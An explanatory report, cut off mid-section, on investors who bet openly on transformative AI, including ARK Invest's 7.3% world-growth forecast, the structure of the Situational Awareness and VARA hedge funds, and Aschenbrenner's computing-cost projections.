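# Investment funds that bet openly on transformative AI

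## What counts as a bet on transformative AI, and how these funds work

A few professional investors say publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon change the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they invest accordingly. The best known are ARK Invest, an American manager of stock-market funds; two American hedge funds, Situational Awareness and Value Aligned Research Advisors (VARA); and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. Around May 2026 the two hedge funds together managed about $40 billion, according to With Intelligence's *Focus on AI companies fuels fastest-growing hedge fund managers in industry's history*. VARA, the older of the two, began trading in 2022.

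Almost every large stock portfolio now contains AI companies, because Nvidia and its biggest customers make up so much of the market. Owning their shares is therefore very weak evidence that an investor expects AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Identifying the investors who do expect this requires a definition of transformative AI and some evidence that they are betting on it.

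### Transformative AI, AGI and the AGI thesis

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by their abilities. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that sets off "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", as Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which SoftBank calls artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far more capable than any human.

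A laboratory could build AGI and the economy might still change slowly, if companies were slow to adopt it, regulators restricted it or electricity ran short. AI could also be transformative without being AGI. One of the fuller definitions that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave in 2016, reproduced in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, covers AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some important technology. Such a system need not be good at anything else. Investors have more reason to care about effects than abilities, because the return on a company's shares depends on its profits rather than on the test scores of the models that run on its chips.

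An investor holds the "AGI thesis" if they claim publicly that change on the scale of AGI is near and that particular assets will gain or lose from it. The timing matters because someone who expects AGI in 2090 has no special reason to buy memory chips today.

Definitions by historical comparison are vague. Muehlhauser writes that most people who encounter Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares several definitions, says it remains unclear what it would mean for one of Karnofsky's examples, AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, to bring about change comparable to the industrial revolution.

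### Growth rates as doubling times

Some researchers avoid this vagueness by using numerical thresholds. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites a draft report in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes gross world product (the output of the whole world economy) grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth more strictly, as a year in which real gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes recoveries. An economy that lost half its output in a catastrophe and then regained a third of the loss within a year would grow by about 33% but still be poorer than before the catastrophe.

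Real GDP growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. Small differences in the growth rate lead to very large differences in output over time, which is easier to see from doubling times. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Real growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1%, close to the recent world rate | about 23 years | 2.1 |
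| 7.3%, ARK's forecast for the world | about 10 years | 5.8 |
| 30%, explosive growth | under 3 years | about 700 |

At 3.1% annual growth, the world economy doubles perhaps three times in a lifetime, while at 30% it would do so in about eight years. ARK's figure would be an enormous change by ordinary standards, but it is well below Cotra's threshold, so ARK could be right about growth even if transformative AI, as Cotra defined it, never arrives.

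Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They caution against much confidence in that prediction because it applies economic models outside the conditions in which they have been seen to work. The AGI thesis also requires the change to come within the life of an investment and the investor to have picked the assets that gain.

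### Which investors pass the test

A fund is betting openly on transformative AI if its manager has said publicly that AGI-scale change is coming and presents the portfolio as a consequence of that belief. Outsiders need the public statement to tell a forecast about AGI from an ordinary liking for semiconductor shares. The manager must also link the forecast to the portfolio, because a manager can expect AGI without investing on that basis.

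Situational Awareness easily qualifies because of its founder's essay and public statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay in June 2024 on how soon AGI might arrive, and named the firm after it. At a Stanford event that September, he described the firm as "an investment firm focused on AGI" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The firm's website has been less consistent. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported on 1 August 2026 that the site consisted of one sentence describing an AGI-focused investment adviser (*大跌67%！"AI股神"道歉，基金资产急剧缩水*, 2026). Another version of the firm's site doesn't mention AGI. It describes a "global equity investor" that expects AI to be the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade, a description that could also fit many conventional fund managers.

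ARK qualifies because it has published a growth forecast in which much of the growth comes from AI, and its funds hold the companies it expects to benefit. SoftBank qualifies because its founder, Masayoshi Son, has told shareholders that the company's purpose is to help bring about artificial superintelligence.

VARA probably belongs with the other three, but the public evidence for including it is thinner. It has no website, according to iter.ca's *What is Value Aligned Research Advisors?*, a personal blog post that pieces together the firm's strategy from its regulatory filings. The brochure that VARA files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) says that it invests mainly in the shares and options of AI companies, and lists "Artificial Intelligence takeover attempts" among the risks to those investments. This unusual warning suggests that the manager takes very powerful AI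 seriously, but it isn't a forecast that such AI will arrive. The blog post also concludes that the people behind VARA expect a great expansion in the computing power used for AI, but this is an inference from the firm's holdings and from who those people are.

Ordinary AI-themed funds don't count as bets on transformative AI because they can succeed under much weaker assumptions. *It doesn't need to be a roller coaster* (Knab, 2026) describes a planned $200 million fund whose manager, Suhail Ahmad, wants to profit from an "AI Supercycle" while using hedges to limit the volatility that keeps investors away. A supercycle is a long boom in spending. It could last for years and make the fund's investors rich even if AI mattered only about as much as the internet did, so the fund's returns would be weak evidence about AGI.

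Quantitative funds that use AI to trade don't count as bets on transformative AI for a different reason. They use AI as a tool and may have no view about its future. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises research by Chen, Sialm and Xu, who examined the strategy descriptions of 7,896 US hedge funds and labelled a fund "AI-driven" only if it named specific AI techniques for predicting prices and generating trading signals. Such funds held about $12 billion in 2024, mostly in strategies that trade liquid instruments across many markets. Their returns were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation between pairs of funds of 0.021, against 0.124 among other funds (a correlation of 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly). Funds that shared a bet on the future of AI ought to have much more closely correlated returns.

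### The four investors

Cathie Wood founded **ARK Invest** in 2014 and still runs it. The firm invests in what it calls disruptive innovation, which includes robotics, genomics and digital currencies as well as AI. It makes much of its research public, and its best-known fund is the ARK Innovation ETF.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with no previous career in finance, founded the San Francisco firm **Situational Awareness** in September 2024. Its director of research is Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, and its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). The firm buys both listed shares and stakes in private companies.

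**VARA.** Ben Hoskin, a former bond trader, and David Field, formerly of the trading firm Hudson River Trading, lead VARA from Princeton, New Jersey. It began in 2022 by managing a single account and opened its hedge fund in March 2025. Its main early clients were philanthropic foundations. VARA buys only publicly traded shares, according to With Intelligence.

**SoftBank.** Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software distributor and has led it since. The company expanded into telecommunications and then into technology investing on a very large scale. The parent company, SoftBank Group, trades on the Tokyo stock exchange. Its AI holdings include the chip designer Arm and a large stake in OpenAI.

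### Three ways to hold the bet

These investors use three legal forms, and the form decides who can put money in and how fast they can take it out.

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a pool of investments whose shares trade on a stock exchange, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy in for the price of one share and sell the same day. Specialist trading firms can exchange a basket of the underlying shares for new ETF shares, or ETF shares for the underlying ones, which keeps the ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. ARK publishes its ETFs' holdings every trading day, so outsiders can follow them far more closely than a hedge fund's.

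SoftBank is a listed investment company that owns stakes in other businesses and has debts of its own. Its shareholders can't ask SoftBank for their share of the assets back. They can only sell their shares to another investor at the market price, which may be well below the value of the stakes after debts. Son therefore doesn't have to sell any of the stakes to pay out shareholders who lose faith.

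A hedge fund is a private pool for wealthy individuals and institutions, with much more freedom to borrow and to bet on falling prices than public funds have. Situational Awareness's main fund had 81 owners and a minimum investment of $5 million in April 2026, according to HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, which draws on the firm's SEC disclosures. The fund relies on a US exemption from the rules for public funds, available to pools open only to "qualified purchasers". An individual generally needs at least $5 million in investments to qualify. Much of the money in such funds comes through allocators, the institutions and family offices that choose which managers to back. VARA also runs separate accounts, in each of which it trades a single client's assets.

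A venture capital fund would be a more natural way to bet on AI start-ups. One investor in Situational Awareness told Goldman that he had asked Aschenbrenner about this. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets, where an investor can trade large sums quickly, would let a fund take full advantage of it.

Hedge funds usually charge a management fee, a yearly percentage of the assets, and a performance fee, a share of the profits. VARA's management fee is negotiable up to 1% a year, with a $10 million minimum investment, according to TrueAdvisor's *Value Aligned Research Advisors, LLC*, so a client investing the minimum pays at most about $100,000 a year before any performance fee. A performance fee gives the manager a share of the gains but not of the losses. A manager who takes 20% of the profits, a traditional rate, earns $100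 million when a $1 billion fund gains 50%, but repays nothing when it loses 50%. Many funds limit this imbalance with a high-water mark, under which the manager earns no further performance fee until the fund has passed its previous peak.

Hedge funds also restrict withdrawals. During a lock-up, investors can't take their money out, so the fund can keep its investments when prices fall instead of having to sell them to pay departing clients. Many of Situational Awareness's early investors could not withdraw before September 2026, as Zhang Yaqi reported in *"AI股神"致信投资者* (2026) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

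### Positions, options and borrowed money

A long position gains when a price rises. Owning a share is the most common kind. A short position gains when a price falls. To take one, a fund borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender. If it sells at $100 and buys back at $70, it keeps $30 a share, less the cost of borrowing. If the price rises to $250 instead, the fund loses $150 a share, which is more than the share was worth at the start, and there is no upper limit on such losses.

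A fund that expects AGI has reason to take both long and short positions. Goldman reports that Situational Awareness has gone long on semiconductor, infrastructure and power companies and short on industries that could fall behind. Most of those long positions are AI infrastructure stocks, meaning shares of firms that supply chips, memory, data centres, cloud computing or electricity for AI.

Options allow a fund to make either bet with less money. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell on the same terms. Suppose a share trades at $100 and a call at that price costs $8. If the share is at $130 when the option expires, the call is worth $30, nearly four times what the fund paid. If the share is at $100 or below, the fund loses the $8 and no more. A fund can buy puts to profit from a fall or to insure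 shares it already owns. An option's notional value is the value of the shares it refers to, $100 here, and is usually far more than the option cost. Readers of regulatory filings who mistake notional value for cost can overstate a fund's bet many times over.

Leverage means investing with borrowed money. It is usually measured as a fund's total assets divided by its own capital, so a fund with $1 billion from its investors and $1 billion in loans has leverage of 2. The lender is typically a prime broker, a bank that lends money and shares to hedge funds and holds their assets as security. If those assets lose enough value, the bank can make a margin call, which is a demand for more security, and can sell the assets if the fund doesn't meet it. A lock-up restricts when investors can withdraw their money, but it doesn't stop the bank from making a margin call. In July 2026, for example, margin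 calls forced Situational Awareness to sell most of its listed shares, and the fund lost 67% that month.

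## ARK Invest's forecast of 7% world growth

ARK publishes a free report every year on the technologies it invests in. The tenth edition, *Big Ideas 2026* (ARK Invest, 2026), came out in January and covers 13 subjects, from AI agents to reusable rockets. In the opening chapter, *The Great Acceleration*, the firm's chief futurist, Brett Winton (2026), forecasts that world real GDP will grow by 7.3% in 2030, and gives the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast as 3.1%.

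It isn't entirely clear whether 7.3% is a forecast for one year or an average over several. In a recorded presentation of the chapter, ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, Winton expects growth to average more than 7% over the latter half of the decade. Cathie Wood is more cautious in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, expecting growth to accelerate towards 7% or more by 2030. Five years at 7.3% would make the world economy 42% bigger, compared with 16% at a steady 3.1%. If growth instead climbed in equal yearly steps from 3.1% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2030, the economy would be about 31% bigger.

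### Five technologies that speed each other up

ARK groups the technologies it follows into five "innovation platforms": AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains (the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies) and multiomics (the large-scale reading of DNA, RNA, proteins and other biological data). Winton argues that progress in one platform creates demand for another or gives it new abilities, and that AI does this more than any other platform.

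The chapter's main example is rockets. AI companies are running into limits on what they can build on the ground, so they may put chips on solar-powered satellites. Winton estimates that computing in orbit costs about 30% more than computing on the ground at current launch prices, but would cost about 25% less at the launch prices ARK expects. Supplying 100 gigawatts of AI computing this way would raise demand for rockets to as much as 60 times ARK's earlier estimate.

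ARK's analysts score these links. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023), a score of 1 meant that one technology could multiply another's market value by ten. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, scored 4.3 in total, more than twice as much as any other. Winton reports that ARK's overall measure of these links rose by 35% in 2025. But the scores are the analysts' own estimates of potential market value, so the increase mainly reflects ARK's growing optimism. Winton also doesn't show how ARK gets from the scores to GDP growth.

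### Wright's law

ARK expects falling costs to spread these technologies through the economy. It forecasts those costs with Wright's law, the observation that the cost of making something tends to fall by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. At a panel in May 2026, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (2026), Wood put the fall per doubling at 40% for reading a human genome, 50% for industrial robots and 54% for AI hardware and software combined.

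Suppose manufacturers have built one million robots of some kind and the latest one costs $40,000. If the cost falls by 50% each time the total number built doubles, a robot costs $20,000 once they have built two million, $10,000 at four million and $5,000 at eight million. In general, a cost that starts at C and falls by a fraction r with each doubling is C × (1 − r)^d after d doublings.

The law relates cost to units produced, so it gives no dates. The $5,000 robot is three years away if total production doubles every year, and twelve years away if it doubles every four years. ARK therefore needs a separate sales forecast to say anything about 2030, and it has got sales badly wrong before. Wood told the panel that in 2021 ARK did not understand that the supply shock would last three years and hurt unit growth.

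Lower costs don't guarantee a bigger industry either. In the example, the third and fourth million robots bring in about as much money together as the second million did, because each robot costs half as much. Spending on robots rises only if the doublings come faster. Real GDP could still grow, since it adjusts for price changes, but investors who own the robot makers would gain less.

### The capital investment sum

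Capital investment, such as spending on data centres, robotaxis and business software, is the only cause of faster world growth that Winton quantifies. He writes that investment prompted by the five platforms could by itself add 1.9 percentage points to annual real growth. He doesn't state the baseline, but it is most likely the IMF's 3.1%, because he also writes that growth could beat consensus forecasts by more than four points a year.

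| Step in the forecast | Percentage points of growth |
|---|---|
| IMF forecast | 3.1 |
| Extra capital investment | 1.9 |
| Other effects, with no figure from ARK | 2.3 |
| ARK's forecast for 2030 | 7.3 |

Capital investment thus explains about 45% of the gap between ARK's forecast and the IMF's. Using the 3% average of the past 125 years as the baseline would increase the unquantified part of the gap only from 2.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Double counting is a more serious problem, because the IMF's forecasters know about the AI boom and their 3.1% presumably includes some of the same data centres.

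Winton doesn't show how he arrived at 1.9 points, but one possible derivation uses Wood's figures. In the ARK Invest overview, she compares current technology investment with the car boom of the early 1900s, which reached 3–4% of GDP, and predicts a rise to 12%. Railway investment peaked at 5–6%. A rise of eight or nine percentage points over five years would add roughly 1.6 to 1.8 points a year to growth if no other spending shrank. If the figure comes from this calculation, most of the boost is temporary. Once investment stops rising as a share of GDP, it no longer adds directly to growth, and any further acceleration has to come from what the new equipment produces.

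Data centres account for little of this. Wood expects yearly spending on them to rise from about $500 billion to $1.4 trillion by 2030. The extra $900 billion is less than 1% of a world economy worth well over $100 trillion, so it would add under 0.2 points a year. Most of the 1.9 points must therefore come from software, robotaxis and other equipment that companies have barely started to buy.

Other investment may also shrink. Oxford Economics' *Global investment growth to stay slow* (2026) forecast in May that capital spending in the G7 would rise by only 2% this year. It attributed most of the strength of US investment to AI and described other US investment as weak since mid-2023. Winton answers that the money for data centres had been sitting idle as cash on the balance sheets of big technology companies. But that cash was in bank deposits and securities, which finance other people's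 spending. The effect on growth depends on whether there are idle workers, factories and power stations for the new investment to use.

### What ARK offers for the other 2.3 points

Winton argues that, besides speeding up investment, a new technology can earn a higher return on the money invested, bring unpaid activity into GDP and free people's time for better uses. He doesn't divide the remaining 2.3 points among these effects, but he works through an example of a humanoid robot in an American home.

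Winton values the upkeep of an average owner-occupied home at about $68,000 a year, of which only $2,600 appears in GDP because the owners do the rest themselves. A robot would add about $62,000 a year to GDP:

- $20,000 for the robot itself, spread over its life
- $3,600 for running it on jobs that the household now pays others to do
- $7,100 for running it on jobs that nobody does now
- $31,000 from the owners, who would spend half of the time they saved on paid work

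He calculates that if 80% of American households got a robot within five years, US growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%.

Half of the gain comes from people taking on more paid work at average wages, but ARK also expects AI agents and robots to do much more of the work. Wood responds to fears about jobs by saying that AI will make it far easier to start a business, and that space and the digital economy will create new kinds of work. That may be right, but the example depends on tens of millions of homeowners finding this extra work within a few years.

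The bigger problem is timing. Winton's presentation dates heavy investment in humanoid robots to the 2030s, and another slide in *Big Ideas 2026* suggests that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, might reach human-level ability by around 2030. A robot that becomes good enough in 2030 can't be in most homes by then, so the robots could support a forecast for 2035 but lend almost no support to this one.

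Much of the forecast growth would then have to come from robotaxis. Keeney (2023), in *Autonomous Taxis May Have The Most Impact On GDP Of Any Innovation*, estimated for ARK that they could add 2–3 percentage points to world growth by 2030, about the amount still unexplained. She expected gains of $30 trillion a year and losses of $4 trillion. The losses would come from fewer repairs and hospital stays, less fuel and maintenance, and fewer private cars. The largest gain, $17 trillion, was the value of what passengers would do with the time they no longer spent driving. Fares would bring in about $9 trillion.

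I expect that item is far too high, because Winton himself thinks passengers will probably watch Netflix.

 A Netflix subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many hours they watch, so most of that free time would add little to GDP.

The number of vehicles is less of an obstacle. Wood calculates that 24 million robotaxis could cover every urban mile Americans travel, and Americans buy about 15 million cars a year. Winton's team expects robotaxis to be commonplace in major cities worldwide by 2027, according to Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events*.

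### Growth in steps

ARK also argues from history, independently of its estimates for individual technologies. Winton plots world growth since 100,000 BC as a series of steps, from 0.037% a year to 0.14%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 3%. Wood points out that the last step, around 1900, was a fivefold increase and followed the arrival of railways, telephones, electricity and the internal combustion engine. Going from 3% to 7.3% would multiply growth by only about two and a half, which she calls conservative given that five platforms are developing at once.

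The history is good evidence that growth can change a great deal, but much weaker evidence about when it will. Winton's horizontal axis shows the number of years left until 2030 on a logarithmic scale, so the 900 years from 1030 to 1930 take up as much room as the 90 years from 1930 to 2020, or the nine from 2020 to 2029. This scale makes the steps look evenly spaced and puts the next one at the right-hand edge, in 2030.

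An earlier version of the chart counted down to 2050 instead. In ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth* (2024), Winton admitted that the axis scaling was "doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes to the fit could move the date of the acceleration. ARK chose 2050 because it fitted the historical data best. Counting down to 2100 would have given a later acceleration from the same data.

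Under one theory of why growth sped up in the past, AI would have to do more than ARK assumes to speed it up again. Open Philanthropy, whose data Winton uses in his chart, attributes the long acceleration to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. The loop broke in the late 19th century, when richer societies stopped having more children. AI could restart it by automating work quickly enough, since companies can build more computers when output rises. A robotaxi that replaces a driver raises output once without restarting the loop, and growth then returns to its old rate unless another technology follows.

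### Innovation companies' share of the stock market

ARK expects most of the gains to go to the kind of company it buys. Companies and cryptocurrencies tied to the five platforms make up about 20% of world stock market value today and could reach about 70% by 2030, according to Ray Data Co's *ARK Invest — Big Ideas 2026* (2026), a summary of the report. Winton's figure in the presentation is "more than 60%".

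The lower figure fits ARK's growth rates better. Winton projects that the value of innovation companies will grow by 35% a year from 2025 to 2030 while everything else shrinks by 4% a year. If innovation companies start at 20 and everything else at 80, they reach about 90 and 65 after five years, which gives innovation companies a 58% share. To reach 70%, innovation companies would have to start with about 30% of the market.

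Winton also assumes that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by 9% a year. With real growth of 7.3%, this implies inflation of about 1.6%. But Haider (2026), in *Cathie Wood Forecasts More Than 7% GDP Growth, Negative Inflation*, reports that Wood predicted that same month that prices would fall. If they did, nominal growth would be lower than real growth, and Winton's figure would require real growth above 9%. The difference matters to investors because companies earn their profits in nominal dollars.

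Winton cites railways as a precedent, noting that they made up more than 60% of US stock market value in 1870. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst on the Milken Institute panel, offered a less encouraging precedent in mobile phone networks. Mobile data use grew many thousandfold, but most of the network operators' shares are still below their 2000 prices because other companies captured the value. The companies that ARK owns could likewise be poor investments even if world growth reaches 7%.

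### How the forecast has changed

Wood made her boldest growth forecast on 22 May 2022, when she tweeted that breakthroughs in AGI could raise GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50% within 6–12 years, as The Deep Dive reported at the time. She said new models from OpenAI and Google had brought forward the expected arrival of AGI, according to *ARK's Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade*. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) gave the much lower figure of 7%, and ARK has stayed close to it since.

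| Date | Growth forecast | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 30–50% a year, between 2028 and 2034 | AGI |
| July 2023 | About 6% by 2030 | Robotaxis alone |
| January 2024 | More than 7% on average over seven years | Robots, robotaxis and AI for office workers |
| January 2026 | 7.3% in 2030 | Five platforms, with 1.9 points from investment |
| May 2026 | 6–8% within five years | Productivity growth |

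Only the 2022 forecast amounts to explosive growth. ARK's argument also no longer relies on AGI. Winton's 2026 chapter doesn't mention it, and in February 2024 he wrote that robots and robotaxis alone could produce almost all of the acceleration in growth. If AGI arrived and automated most work, the 7.3% forecast might be much too low.

ARK has kept forecasting world growth of about 7% as the time left to reach it has shrunk. In January 2024 it expected growth to average more than 7% over the next seven years. Growth then stayed near 3% for two years, so it would have had to average about 8.6% over the remaining five for the forecast to hold. The IMF cut its forecast for 2026 by 0.2 points in the spring, according to *What will growth look like in the new economy?* (2026). If growth this year is about 3%, it would have to average about 8.4% from 2027 to 2030 to meet Winton's newer forecast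 of a 7.3% average for the second half of the decade.

### Whether adoption can be fast enough

Several of Wood's fellow panellists in May thought she expected too much too soon. Zoe Cruz, a former president of Morgan Stanley, said that electricity took 20–40 years to transform many businesses. Austan Goolsbee of the US Federal Reserve recalled predictions from 15 years ago that self-driving vehicles would put every professional driver out of work within five years. The writer Sebastian Mallaby argued that AI can be impressive without being useful enough to change how people work, though he made an exception for programming.

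Wood replied that innovation happens slowly and then all at once, and that the technologies are now ready and cheap enough, which they weren't in 1999. She pointed to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026. ARK had gone from paying $20 a month for an AI subscription to paying $200, and Winton was willing to pay $2,000.

This is good evidence that businesses are adopting AI software very quickly, and it weakens the comparison with electricity. But $30 billion is about 0.03% of the world economy, and ARK's forecast relies heavily on vehicles, robots and power stations, which take longer to build and need permits. ARK's earlier research allowed for such delays. Its white paper on the five platforms, ARK Invest (2019), said that companies in past technological revolutions invested at low returns until the new technology reached critical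 mass. *Big Ideas 2024* assumed that each major technology would reduce output at first and raise productivity later.

Shortages could slow growth further. *Big Ideas 2026* estimates that the world needs to invest about $10 trillion in electricity by 2030. Cruz warned that investors are assuming capital will stay cheap and plentiful. Goolsbee said that people who expect a boom spend the money before the extra output exists, which can overheat the economy and force central banks to raise interest rates. Wood expects higher productivity to lower inflation instead, but that requires the productivity gains to come before the spending.

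Other forecasters who are optimistic about AI expect much less growth than ARK. Vanguard, a very large fund manager, predicts US growth of 3% in 2027 and calls this well above consensus (InvestorDaily, 2026). The Productivity Commission's *Foundations for a flourishing Australia* estimates that AI could add about 0.4% a year to Australian labour productivity over a decade, and more if it also speeds up innovation. The extra 4.2 points of world growth in ARK's forecast are about ten times that 0.4%.

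### ARK's interest in the forecast

ARK earns fees on the money it manages, so it gains when a forecast persuades people to buy its funds. In the ARK Invest presentation, Winton projects that ordinary companies will lose value, then tells viewers that everyone needs meaningful exposure to innovation. According to a notice in a copy of *Big Ideas 2023*, ARK pays one promoter, Resolute Investment Managers, 25% of its advisory fees from clients Resolute refers. ARK also owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Wood told the panel.

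ARK discloses these interests and warns in its slides that forecasts are inherently limited. Wood says she founded the firm to meet a need for research that others had neglected, and that start-ups now use its research to estimate the size of their markets. ARK's interests give it a reason to prefer a high number to a low one, though they don't make the forecast wrong. That incentive is stronger because ARK collects its fees now, while the official figures for 2030 won't appear until 2031.

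### Whether GDP figures could prove ARK wrong

ARK has long argued that economic statistics miss some of the benefits of technology. In 2024 Winton wrote that these statistics might not capture the effects of AI software, blockchains and multiomics. Ray Data Co (2026) summarises a January interview in which Wood and her hosts debated whether GDP is "fundamentally broken", since cured diseases and cheaper services can lower measured GDP.

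The argument is partly right. Wood estimates that a one-time cure for hereditary angioedema, a rare swelling disorder, would save the health system $11 million per patient, while its maker could charge about $3 million. Spending on the disease would fall by $8 million per patient, even though patients would be better off. But patients and insurers would spend much of the savings on other things, which would count toward GDP. Cheaper services are a weaker example. If the price of a taxi ride halves and people take the same number of rides, nominal GDP falls but real GDP, which ARK forecasts, does not.

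GDP can also overstate gains, which helps ARK's forecast. When a parent who used to drive the children to school pays for a robotaxi instead, GDP rises by the fare although the children make the same journey. Much of the gain from household robots likewise comes from counting work that people used to do unpaid. ARK can't reasonably include these gains in its 7.3% forecast and then dismiss GDP as a faulty measure if growth falls short.

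As published, the forecast is easy to test, because ARK compares it with an IMF forecast of the same official statistic. If measured growth in 2030 is 3% or 4%, ARK will have been wrong. It could still argue that people's lives had improved by more than GDP showed, but that is a different claim and would need its own measure. *Big Ideas 2024* mixed the two claims by adding real GDP growth to consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, in a single chart.

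ARK has also made predictions that don't depend on how statisticians measure GDP, including $1.4 trillion a year of spending on data centres by 2030 and robotaxis in major cities by 2027. If those came true and measured growth stayed at 3%, the complaint about GDP would deserve serious consideration. Slow adoption would be a much simpler explanation for the low growth if these predictions failed too.

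## The written arguments of the AGI hedge funds

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for his hedge fund begins with AGI, unlike ARK's growth forecast, which doesn't depend on it. He made that case in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, the essay that gave the fund its name, and in a four-hour interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the same day as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. VARA has published almost nothing, so outsiders have to infer its thesis from a regulatory brochure and the trade press.

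Aschenbrenner forecasts how fast AI will improve and how much computing that will take. He also forecasts which companies will earn the profits. The first forecast could be right even if the second is wrong.

### From computing power to superintelligence

The essay's forecast about AI rests on "effective compute", the raw computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Aschenbrenner (2024) estimates that each factor was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3.2). At that rate, effective compute grows about tenfold each year and about 10,000-fold over four years.

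He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing the limits that keep a clever model from being useful. A chatbot that can use a computer and stay with a task for weeks becomes more like a remote colleague. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's, and those of GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student's. Another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Laboratories could then run hundreds of millions of copies as AI researchers, and he thinks they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one.

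The comparison with schoolchildren is loose, but several of the forecasts based on it have done well. Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard, reports 88% for GPT-5 and 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

AI has also begun to speed up AI research, though by much less than tenfold so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for Tencent News, Xiao Jing (2026) attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

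### What the computing would cost

In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster (a large group of chips working as one computer) that trained GPT-4 and projects that clusters will become ten times bigger every two years. He measures their size in H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, and assumes each H100 needs about a kilowatt of electricity.

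| Year | Size in H100s | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

A hundred gigawatts is more than a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought that AGI itself would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, and that the trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence. These figures cover only the largest cluster in each year. He expected total AI investment to roughly double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

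Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was about right. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site at $32 billion. Once complete, the site will need as much electricity as the people of Seattle use. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, compared with the 100 times Aschenbrenner forecast.

Companies are already making commitments on the scale of the 2028 row. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, estimates that Microsoft has contracted for more than 10 gigawatts, worth about $300 billion. But Microsoft's total covers many separate leases and building projects, while Aschenbrenner was describing a single training cluster. He also forecast more than $1 trillion of AI investment a year by 2027. A Carnegie Endowment paper cites an April 2026 CNBC report that big technology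 companies' capital spending was expected to pass $1 trillion in 2027, although some of that will not go on AI.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was a little early. He expected one of the technology giants to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought a $100-a-month AI add-on, he argued, Microsoft would take in $140 billion a year. By October 2026 Anthropic had annualised revenue of $81 billion, according to Ifeng's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a Chinese report on one of his later letters. That is close to his number, but Anthropic isn't one of the giants he had in mind, so an investor who bought Microsoft because of the forecast would have picked the wrong company.

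### The bottleneck argument

If AI companies' revenue reaches a trillion dollars, the profit could go to the laboratories, the cloud companies, the chip makers or the owners of power stations. Competition could also pass most of the benefit to customers. In 2024, Aschenbrenner looked for whatever would run short.

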